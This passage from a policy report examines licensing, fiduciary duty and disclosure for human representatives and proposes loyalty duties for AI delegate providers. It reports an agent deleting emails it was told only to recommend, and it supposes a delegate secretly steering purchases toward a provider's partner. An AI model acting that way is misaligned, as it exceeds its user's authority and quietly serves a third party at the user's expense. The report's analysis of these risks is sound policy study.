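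Stricter entry rules would also be an expensive way to raise the standard. In Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham's economic model, letting agents compete on commissions increases sales by 3.7%, partly because beginners have to work cheaply and fewer people enter. Achieving the same result with fixed commissions would require the cost of becoming an agent to rise more than sixfold, to $124,000.

### Mortgage brokers and their bonds

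States used to set very different rules for mortgage brokers, and *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter* (Kleiner and Todd, 2007) compared them. Most of the rules had no clear connection with how borrowers fared, according to The Region, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The exception was the requirement that brokers post a bond or have a minimum net worth, which was associated with worse results. States with a tighter requirement had fewer brokers, who earned slightly more, and fewer subprime loans, but they also had higher foreclosure rates and a larger share of loans with high interest rates.

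One explanation is that bonding requirements kept small brokers out and left borrowers with fewer offers to compare. Another is that states with more troubled mortgage markets had introduced tougher rules. Kleiner and Todd did not claim to have established the cause. In a presentation at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Kleiner (2008) concluded that licensing did not look like "a silver bullet" for abuses, though it might have some role.

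We also cannot tell whether the brokers behind the high-rate loans were disloyal. A broker might have raised the rate to earn a larger yield spread premium, or the borrower might have been a bad risk.

A bond protects borrowers less than it may appear to. Suppose a broker with a $50,000 bond overcharges 200 clients by $2,000 each. The bond would cover only an eighth of the $400,000 loss, and it would pay only clients who discovered the overcharge and could prove the broker had broken a rule.

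Congress set national minimum standards for licensing mortgage originators in 2008, after Kleiner and Todd's study. The effect on borrowers is hard to isolate because the housing crash was already under way and the ban on pay linked to interest rates followed in 2011.

### Financial advisers who offend again

The evidence about loyalty is much better for financial advisers, because American regulators publish their disciplinary records. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal and regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the median settlement was $40,000.

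Some of these cases could involve carelessness rather than disloyalty, but the results were similar when Egan and colleagues counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud or trading without permission. The records also leave out misconduct that clients and regulators never noticed.

Advisers with a record of misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If they make up 7% of the profession, they account for about a third of new cases (5 × 7%). Registration didn't keep dishonest people out, but it produced records that could have identified many of the riskiest advisers.

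About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost or left their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. However, 44% of the offenders who departed found another job in the industry within a year. So out of 100 offenders, roughly 50 stayed at their firms and another 22 moved to a different one.

These advisers tended to move to firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Such firms were also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary savers and in counties with older and less educated residents. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in clients who don't know they can look up an adviser's record.

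Screening before registration can also identify some risks. *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* (Law and Mills, 2019) found that advisers who had a criminal record before they entered the profession attracted more complaints and larger settlements. Law's earlier version of the research, *Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors*, found that they made up 2.3% of advisers and were 32% more likely to receive a complaint. On those figures, excluding all of them would reduce complaints by only about 3%. A regulator would prevent far more harm by acting on what advisers do after they register.

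The most encouraging result for licensing comes from a 2010 change to the qualification exam for investment advisers, which reduced the material on rules and ethics and added more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught*, compared advisers who had the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave a firm during a scandal.

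Egan and colleagues found that about one adviser in 100 offends each year. At that rate, a fall of a quarter means 25 fewer offenders a year among 10,000 advisers, which is a large effect for a few exam questions. The two groups qualified at different times and may have differed in other ways, but Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam changed advisers' sense of what conduct was acceptable.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, can bar people from the industry, sometimes within weeks of discovering a problem, but clients may already have been harmed by then. FINRA's *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection* describes a broker who made over 3,500 trades in the accounts of a 93-year-old client, generating about $735,000 in commissions. Since January 2022, according to its *Protecting Investors from Misconduct Overview*, FINRA has also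 been able to put extra obligations on firms with a significant history of misconduct, which is a sensible way to deal with firms that employ many offenders.

### Do clients care about licences?

A licence can also guide clients' choices if they notice it. Farronato and colleagues tested this on a website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-improvement workers. Workers could upload proof of a licence, but a badge appeared on their profile only after the website checked it, typically six days later. The wait depended on the website's staff, so the researchers could compare the same worker's success just before and after the badge appeared.

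The licence badge had no detectable effect on whether customers hired a worker, but the worker's first review had one. In a separate national survey, fewer than 1% of customers named licensing among their three main reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence, and most of those learned this when they signed the contract. In the published version, Farronato and colleagues (2024) report some evidence that customers treat reviews as a substitute for licences.

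In states with stricter licensing rules for an occupation, customers got fewer bids and paid higher prices, and they were no happier with the work. This suggests that the rules didn't help customers who ignored licences by keeping bad workers out. Farronato and colleagues found much the same in earlier research on dentists, doctors, electricians and accountants. Stricter rules rarely improved quality, although there were some gains among teachers.

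Farronato and colleagues warn that their ratings could miss rare disasters and faults that appear years later. Ratings of negotiators would miss more. A homeowner can see that a tap leaks, but a client may never find out that her representative steered her to a worse deal. Reviews are therefore a weaker substitute for licensing when the main worry is loyalty, and few studies of licensing measure loyalty.

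### The robot lawyer

Regulators can already bring cases against companies that sell AI services without licensing the AI, as the FTC did against DoNotPay. The company sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

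ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order required it to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

The order covers claims about quality. It doesn't require the company to pass a test before selling the service, as a licence would, so the company could sell a poor service as long as it didn't overstate the quality. The order also wouldn't help customers whose AI delegate was competent but secretly favoured a sponsor, unless the provider had misled them about the delegate's loyalty.

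### Utah's experiment

In August 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox, a programme that let companies offer legal services the normal rules would forbid, as long as they reported what happened. By January 2024, it had authorised 51 of 105 applicants, and those companies had provided more than 76,000 services.

IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* reports only 14 complaints. Nine involved a defined type of harm, or about one for every 8,500 services. Three audits of service quality found no material harm. These findings call for some caution because IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, is evaluating a programme built largely on its own model.

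The low complaint rate is only weak reassurance, because complaints are a poor measure of hidden harm. If 1% of the services had quietly cost the client money, about 760 people would have been affected. If only one in 85 of them had realised and complained, the programme would have recorded the same nine cases.

The sandbox provides even less evidence about AI acting alone. Lawyers were involved in 79% of the services. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) report in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* that the programme authorised only one company in the category for services with little or no lawyer involvement. The company withdrew before launching.

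A draft report from August 2026, in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers, describes some of the difficulties. Two full-time employees and a volunteer board had to vet the companies without technology experts. The results have no proper benchmark because nobody collects comparable complaints about ordinary lawyers. Meanwhile, the public began using chatbots for legal advice without anyone's authorisation.

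Utah also has a separate office for AI policy, which runs its own sandbox. The office has five employees and has regulated three companies since May 2024. At that ratio, a state would need about 167 employees to oversee 100 providers.

### Exemptions instead of licences

The working group behind the Utah draft recommends disclaimers rather than a licence. Software, including AI, would be exempt from the ban on practising law without authorisation if its provider gave certain warnings. One company that already gives them tells customers that its service is not legal advice, that AI can make mistakes and that no attorney-client privilege applies. These warnings cover quality and legal status but don't tell customers who else pays the provider.

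Texas has created an exemption by statute. Colorado's regulator has instead made a three-year promise not to prosecute providers that meet certain conditions, such as protecting confidentiality, taking reasonable steps to prevent errors, and not acting in a representative capacity. An AI delegate that negotiates a settlement for its user might well fail the last condition, so the policy seems to fit tools that give advice better than tools that bargain.

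A proposed New York bill would restrict professional advice from AI. The developer of Depositron, which helps tenants recover security deposits, told the Utah group that the bill could shut the tool down. A tenant who is owed $1,200 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, so a ban might leave her with no help. The draft also cites research finding that lawyers report unauthorised practice more often than consumers do, which suggests some enforcement protects lawyers from competition.

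### What a licence for an AI delegate could be

A regulator could test an AI delegate far more thoroughly than an exam tests a person. If a delegate completed 3,000 independent trial negotiations without revealing its user's limit, the regulator could be 95% confident that it would reveal the limit in fewer than one in 1,000 similar negotiations. Among a million users, that could still mean up to 1,000 disclosures if each negotiated once, and real opponents might try tactics that the test left out.

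The regulator would need to test loyalty separately, and could do so by assigning commissions at random. With about 33,000 runs in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a commission that raised an airline's share of bookings from 30% to 31%. No one could examine a human travel agent so closely. Existing benchmarks for AI negotiators could supply some scenarios, but the regulator should keep part of the test secret so that providers can't train for it.

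An AI delegate's exam result would apply only to the version tested, whereas a person's result lasts. Retesting every change by hand would delay useful repairs, and exempting small changes would leave a loophole. A better rule would require providers to run an automatic test before each update and allow the regulator to check the live product without warning.

Background checks would apply to the provider, since software has no past employers or criminal record. A regulator could examine the provider's owners, earlier violations and income from merchants. These checks would be the part of the licence most relevant to conflicts of interest.

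Bonds for AI delegates would have to be much larger than those for human representatives, because every copy of a delegate may make the same mistake on the same day. A fault that cost 500,000 users $20 each would create a $10 million loss for one provider. By contrast, a thousand brokers with $50,000 bonds have $50 million of cover between them and are unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same week.

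Revoking a licence could work better for AI than it has for financial advisers, because one decision could stop every copy. But a regulator might hesitate to cut off millions of users mid-deal. Instead, it could order the provider to return to the last approved version, which is impossible with a person. The regulator would also need to keep records on the underlying model, or another company could offer the same faulty delegate under a new name, much as some firms rehire dismissed advisers.

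The cost of testing would fall hardest on small providers. If approval cost $2 million, a company with ten million users would pay 20 cents per user, while one with 20,000 users would pay $100. Large providers might therefore welcome such a rule. A state could reduce the burden on small providers by running the tests at public expense and requiring a licence only for delegates that handle homes, loans or legal claims, where a single bad deal can cost the user thousands of dollars.

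## Do fiduciary duties and disclosure change what representatives do?

A fiduciary duty lets a client sue a representative who puts someone else's interests first, even if their contract never mentioned the conflict. Americans who bought annuities, which are insurance products for funding retirement, did better in states where brokers owed them this duty. But real estate agents and lawyers generally owe it too, and they still have conflicts of interest.

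Requiring representatives to disclose a conflict is a milder remedy with weaker evidence behind it. In a well-known experiment, advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who did not.

### What the duty requires

Under American law, a person becomes another's agent when both agree that he will act on her behalf and under her control. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, take this definition from the Restatement of Agency, a summary of court decisions that judges often follow. The agreement makes him a fiduciary, and he then owes her several duties:

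| Duty | What the representative must do | How a home seller's agent could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the client's benefit and take no secret profit | Take $5,000 from a buyer for recommending his offer |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority the client gave | Promise a buyer a price below the client's minimum |
| Care | Work with the skill and diligence the job normally requires | Suggest an asking price without checking recent sales |
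| Confidentiality | Keep the client's information private and not exploit it | Tell a buyer that the client is behind on her mortgage |
| Candour | Tell the client what she needs to know to decide | Keep quiet about a second offer |

The duty of loyalty covers tricks that the client never thought to forbid. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a client sends her agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills her $10,000 and keeps the difference. She has paid the price she expected, but he has breached that duty because he may not use his position to profit personally.

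The duty also covers how a representative uses a client's information. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that a lawyer who trades shares on what she learned from a client breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing.

The duty of obedience leaves some room for judgement, since no client can spell out everything. Suppose a client tells her agent to send a document overnight for at most $100. If he pays a courier $95 because he has good reason to doubt the $75 postal service, a court would probably accept his choice. If he pays $150, he may owe her the extra $50.

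Courts have three main remedies for disloyalty. Suppose the home seller's agent secretly takes $5,000 from the buyer, persuades his client to accept $300,000 for a home worth $310,000, and earns a $4,500 commission. The seller can claim damages for her $10,000 loss, but she has to prove what the home would have sold for. She can claim the $5,000 without proving a loss. The court may also make the agent give up his commission.

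These remedies deter disloyalty only if clients find out about it. If one client in twenty did, giving up the $5,000 and the commission would cost the agent an average of $475, far less than he gained. Even if he also had to pay the $10,000 in damages, the average would rise only to $975.

Clients can also consent to a conflict, as home sellers do when they agree to dual agency. A representative therefore often satisfies the duty by disclosing the conflict, and the client's protection then depends on whether she understands what she is agreeing to.

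### Annuities with and without the duty

Most professions have no comparison group because all their members owe the same duties. Annuity brokers are an exception, since courts in only some American states treat them as fiduciaries under common law.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this difference to study individual sales of deferred annuities, which a saver pays for now and draws on later. The duty raised savers' returns by 0.25 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk. Over twenty years, $100,000 growing at 4.25% a year instead of 4% would end up worth about $10,800 more.

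The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider two explanations. The duty might raise every firm's fixed costs, for example through more paperwork. Some firms would then stay out of the market, and the average quality of advice would improve only if those firms would have given worse advice than the rest. Alternatively, the duty might make bad advice more expensive, because it can lead to a lawsuit. Firms that stay in the market would then have a reason to recommend better products.

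The difference matters for policy because, if fixed costs explained everything, an annual tax on brokers would have worked as well as a duty of loyalty. Bhattacharya and colleagues used an economic model to separate the effect of fixed costs from the duty's direct effect on advice, and found evidence of both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the advice, though savers who could no longer find a broker would not benefit.

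Any comparison between states has to separate the effect of the duty from the effects of other differences, such as wealthier savers or stricter insurance regulators. But wealthier savers would not easily explain why fewer of the affected firms entered the market.

*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments the buyer chooses. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to buyers', so commissions seem to have influenced sales much more than value for money did.

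In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016. Sales of all variable annuities fell only 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion.

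The Department did not issue the final rule until April 2016, so these sales fell before anyone had to comply. Companies were probably preparing for the rule, although other events could have hurt sales that year. A volatile stock market, for example, can put people off variable annuities. But that would probably have reduced sales of cheap and expensive ones alike, so the much larger fall for expensive ones is better evidence of the rule's effect than the overall decline.

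The totals do not show how many savers switched to cheaper annuities and how many bought none. The difference matters because a saver who avoids an expensive annuity but saves nothing may not be better off. Total sales fell by $6 billion, so sales of the other annuities rose only if the expensive ones had started with more than about 36% of the market.

### What happened to the rule

The first Trump administration began to weaken the 2016 rule before it was implemented in 2017, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

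The Department of Labor tried again in April 2024, when it issued a new definition of a fiduciary. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect, and the Department dropped its appeal in November 2025. The courts struck the rule down on 12 and 17 March 2026, according to the Department's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026). The five-part test from 1975 therefore still applies. One part requires the adviser to give advice regularly, so a broker who makes a single recommendation, even that a client move her life savings, may not be a fiduciary under federal pension law.

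The Department of Labor (2026) has no current plans for another rule. Daniel Aronowitz, the assistant secretary responsible, said the 2024 version wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries where there was no "relationship of trust and confidence". The Department has separately proposed stricter loyalty requirements for people who choose a pension plan's investments, but the proposal doesn't address whether brokers are fiduciaries (National Law Review, *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*).

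Advisers who do count as fiduciaries still face substantial restrictions. Pension law forbids them to take pay that varies with their advice or comes from a third party, unless they qualify for an exemption. A 2020 exemption allows such pay if their advice is in the client's best interest, their pay is reasonable, and they disclose their conflicts in writing. When they recommend moving savings out of a workplace plan, they must also explain in writing why the move suits the client. A senior executive has to certify a yearly review of the firm's compliance (Antonakakis, 2026, *DOL Rollover Requirements Under PTE 2020-02 Remain in Effect*).

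This exemption lets a human fiduciary keep a commission by meeting its conditions, but it excludes advice that comes entirely from software on a website. American pension law is therefore stricter in this respect with software than with people, although the exclusion predates today's AI delegates.

### Why the duty has not been enough elsewhere

A fiduciary duty does not remove the effect of pay on a representative's work. The real estate agents who got 1% to 2% more for their own homes generally owed duties of loyalty to their clients. So did the appointed lawyers in North Carolina who worked fewer hours when the state switched them to flat fees.

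The duty may still have reduced that effect. No study has compared these agents and lawyers with similar ones who owed no duty, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

Fiduciary duty may also work unusually well for annuities. An annuity's charges are written into the contract, so a lawyer can compare two products and ask why the broker recommended the more expensive one. A home seller who accepted $300,000 can't easily show that a better offer would have arrived a week later, and she is unlikely to hire a lawyer to recover a loss of $3,000. An insurer can also protect all its clients from an expensive annuity by no longer selling it, but a real estate firm has no similar way to stop its agents from giving bad advice.

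Loyalty is also different from competence. The Canadian financial advisers who put their own savings into expensive funds seem to have believed in what they sold. A client could perhaps accuse them of carelessness, but a stricter duty of loyalty would not have changed their minds.

### When advisers disclose a conflict

Disclosure is much more popular with policymakers than banning conflicts. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies include it. Disclosure costs little and lets clients decide how much to trust the advice.

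In the main experiment of *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), participants estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate estimates. They got advice from people who knew more about the jar, but some of these advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was high. Participants did not discount the biased advice enough, even when the conflict was disclosed to them. Disclosure also led advisers to exaggerate more.

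To see how this can hurt the client, suppose a jar contains $20. If the adviser keeps his conflict secret, he says $24, and the client, who suspects nothing, guesses $24. If he has to disclose it, he says $29, and the client takes off $3 and guesses $26. Her guess is further from the truth even though she is more sceptical, because the adviser raised his figure by $5 and she subtracted only $3.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect clients to discount what they hear, so they exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel that a client who has been warned is responsible for protecting herself, which makes it easier to mislead her with a clear conscience. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

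Unlike advisers on a mortgage or a lawsuit, the advisers in the coin-jar experiment were not risking a licence or future business. Real clients also sometimes learn whether the advice was good. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and social norms seem to reduce the harm in some of them. But they argue that the experiments with good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser who discloses a conflict is lying on purpose. A patient whose doctor discloses a payment from a drug company can't be sure of that, and the doctor may sincerely believe in the drug.

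In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2021) ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make a conflict worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition should help most when clients can tell good advice from bad. Clients in the experiment can do so once somebody counts the coins, but home sellers and users of AI delegates rarely get such a clear answer.

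Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Deck and Tracy cite a study which found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of both branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. This is hard to interpret as a simple success, because prescriptions of cheap generics should have held steady or risen if doctors had only stopped favouring their sponsors. Another study found that in states that publish drug companies' payments to doctors, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. Publication may therefore have discouraged mainly the doctors with the smallest conflicts.

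The FTC's mortgage experiment revealed a different problem, because disclosure there misled borrowers about which loan was cheaper.

### The case for binding the provider

Riedl and Desai give an example of a disloyal AI delegate. A user wants an item for less than $500. The delegate finds it at $425 and at $450, but pays $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human representative who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

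Developers generally train AI models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims do not cover this case. A delegate that pays $450 has completed the task, can report the price truthfully and has done nothing dangerous. Riedl and Desai want developers to define honesty and harmlessness to include loyalty.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would put a legal duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and operate delegates, starting in areas such as health care and finance. Their proposal has at least four requirements:

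- The companies would disclose referral fees, shared revenue and other commercial ties that could influence the delegate.
- They could not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They would use information from a task only to carry out that task, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses.
- They would get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

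The case for going beyond disclosure is stronger for AI delegates than for human advisers. A borrower can read a form before she signs for a loan, but a user who has told a delegate to buy without asking may not look at a disclosure before the purchase. The user also can't see which options the delegate rejected. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping assistant, which can recommend products and buy from other websites. Users aren't told how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect the result.

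Cain's experiments are a further reason for caution, although nobody seems to have repeated them with companies that provide AI delegates. Software has no conscience for disclosure to ease, but a provider that had disclosed its commissions deep in its terms of service might feel safer about steering users harder toward deals that pay it more.

Stern and Greenwood argue that existing law may already impose the duty, because a provider may be the customer's agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to agree, because agency law requires the client to control what the agent does, and a customer has no such control over a technology company. They want Congress to create the duty by statute, following federal pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A retailer would then owe loyalty to a user while its AI delegate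 shopped for her, but not while setting prices in its own shop.

### Objections to an AI fiduciary

Software can't agree to serve anyone, own assets or suffer a penalty, so Riedl and Desai warn against treating an AI agent as equivalent to a human one. Putting the duty on the provider largely solves this problem, since a company can sign a contract and pay a judgment.

It is harder to say which company should pay. Suppose one company trains a model, and another uses it in a travel app and secretly tells it to favour a partner's hotels. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make both companies fiduciaries. But the company that trained the model may know nothing about the hotel deal, so it would be fairer to hold the travel company responsible for that breach. With open-source software such as OpenClaw, which people can run themselves, there may be no company operating the software to sue.

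The word "fiduciary" might also lead users to trust delegates too much. In February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent had deleted emails after she told it only to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. There is no sign that anyone profited from this. A duty of loyalty would not prevent such mistakes, and users who believed that the law guaranteed good service might check their delegates' work less carefully. A law that also imposed duties of care and obedience would come closer to what "fiduciary" suggests.

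The duty is also vague. The seller charging $450 might offer free returns, and some users would pay $25 for that. A provider could nearly always find a plausible reason for any single purchase. Loyalty benchmarks can catch some clear breaches, and randomly assigning commissions could reveal, over thousands of purchases, a preference for sellers that pay them. But a provider needs to know in advance what the law forbids. "Take no payment from a seller that depends on which product the user buys" is much easier to test than "act in the user's best interests", although it would not cover conflicts its drafters did not foresee.

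A provider may also owe loyalty to users who want the same thing. If two of them ask their delegates to rent the same flat, helping one hurts the other. A lawyer can turn away the second client, but a company with millions of users can't avoid such overlaps.

Private lawsuits would rarely enforce the duty. A user who lost $25 would probably never know, and would have little reason to sue if she did. But a million such purchases would cost users $25 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private enforcement would not be enough, and want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC. Incident reports would help more with deleted emails than with secret steering, because a company has to recognise a harm before it can report it, and a provider that profits from steering has no incentive to look for it.

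The fall in the number of firms selling annuities suggests that a fiduciary duty could also drive some providers out of the market. The duty's legal costs, like the cost of licensing, would probably burden small providers most. If a company with no shop and no advertisers left the market, the remaining providers might have more conflicts of interest.

### Where lawmakers stand

Congress has not passed a law that settles the question. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to imposing a duty of loyalty. It would prohibit conduct that benefits the provider "to the detriment of the user", have providers register with the FTC, and create a registry of those that meet basic privacy and security standards. In August 2026 it was still a discussion draft, and its future was uncertain.

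Colorado has moved towards disclosure instead. In May 2026 it repealed its broad AI law, which had not yet taken effect, and replaced it with one that focuses on transparency. European law already forbids certain large platforms from favouring their own products. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite this rule as a model for AI delegates.

The FTC could act without a new statute, since it already has authority over unfair and deceptive practices and advises companies to disclose ties that could affect an endorsement. Its AI cases, including the one against DoNotPay, have mostly concerned exaggerated claims. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's recent cases against manipulative website design could support action against a delegate that favours its provider, but the agency has not said how it would treat such a delegate.

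Technical standards do not yet deal with loyalty either. The common protocols that connect AI agents to shops and to one another control how they exchange information, not whose interests they serve. Delegates often log in with their users' passwords, so a shop or bank can't tell that it is dealing with software or see what the user authorised. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on ways to identify AI agents and verify their authority. Warner's draft would have NIST write a standard for this, but would not yet require registered providers to use it.
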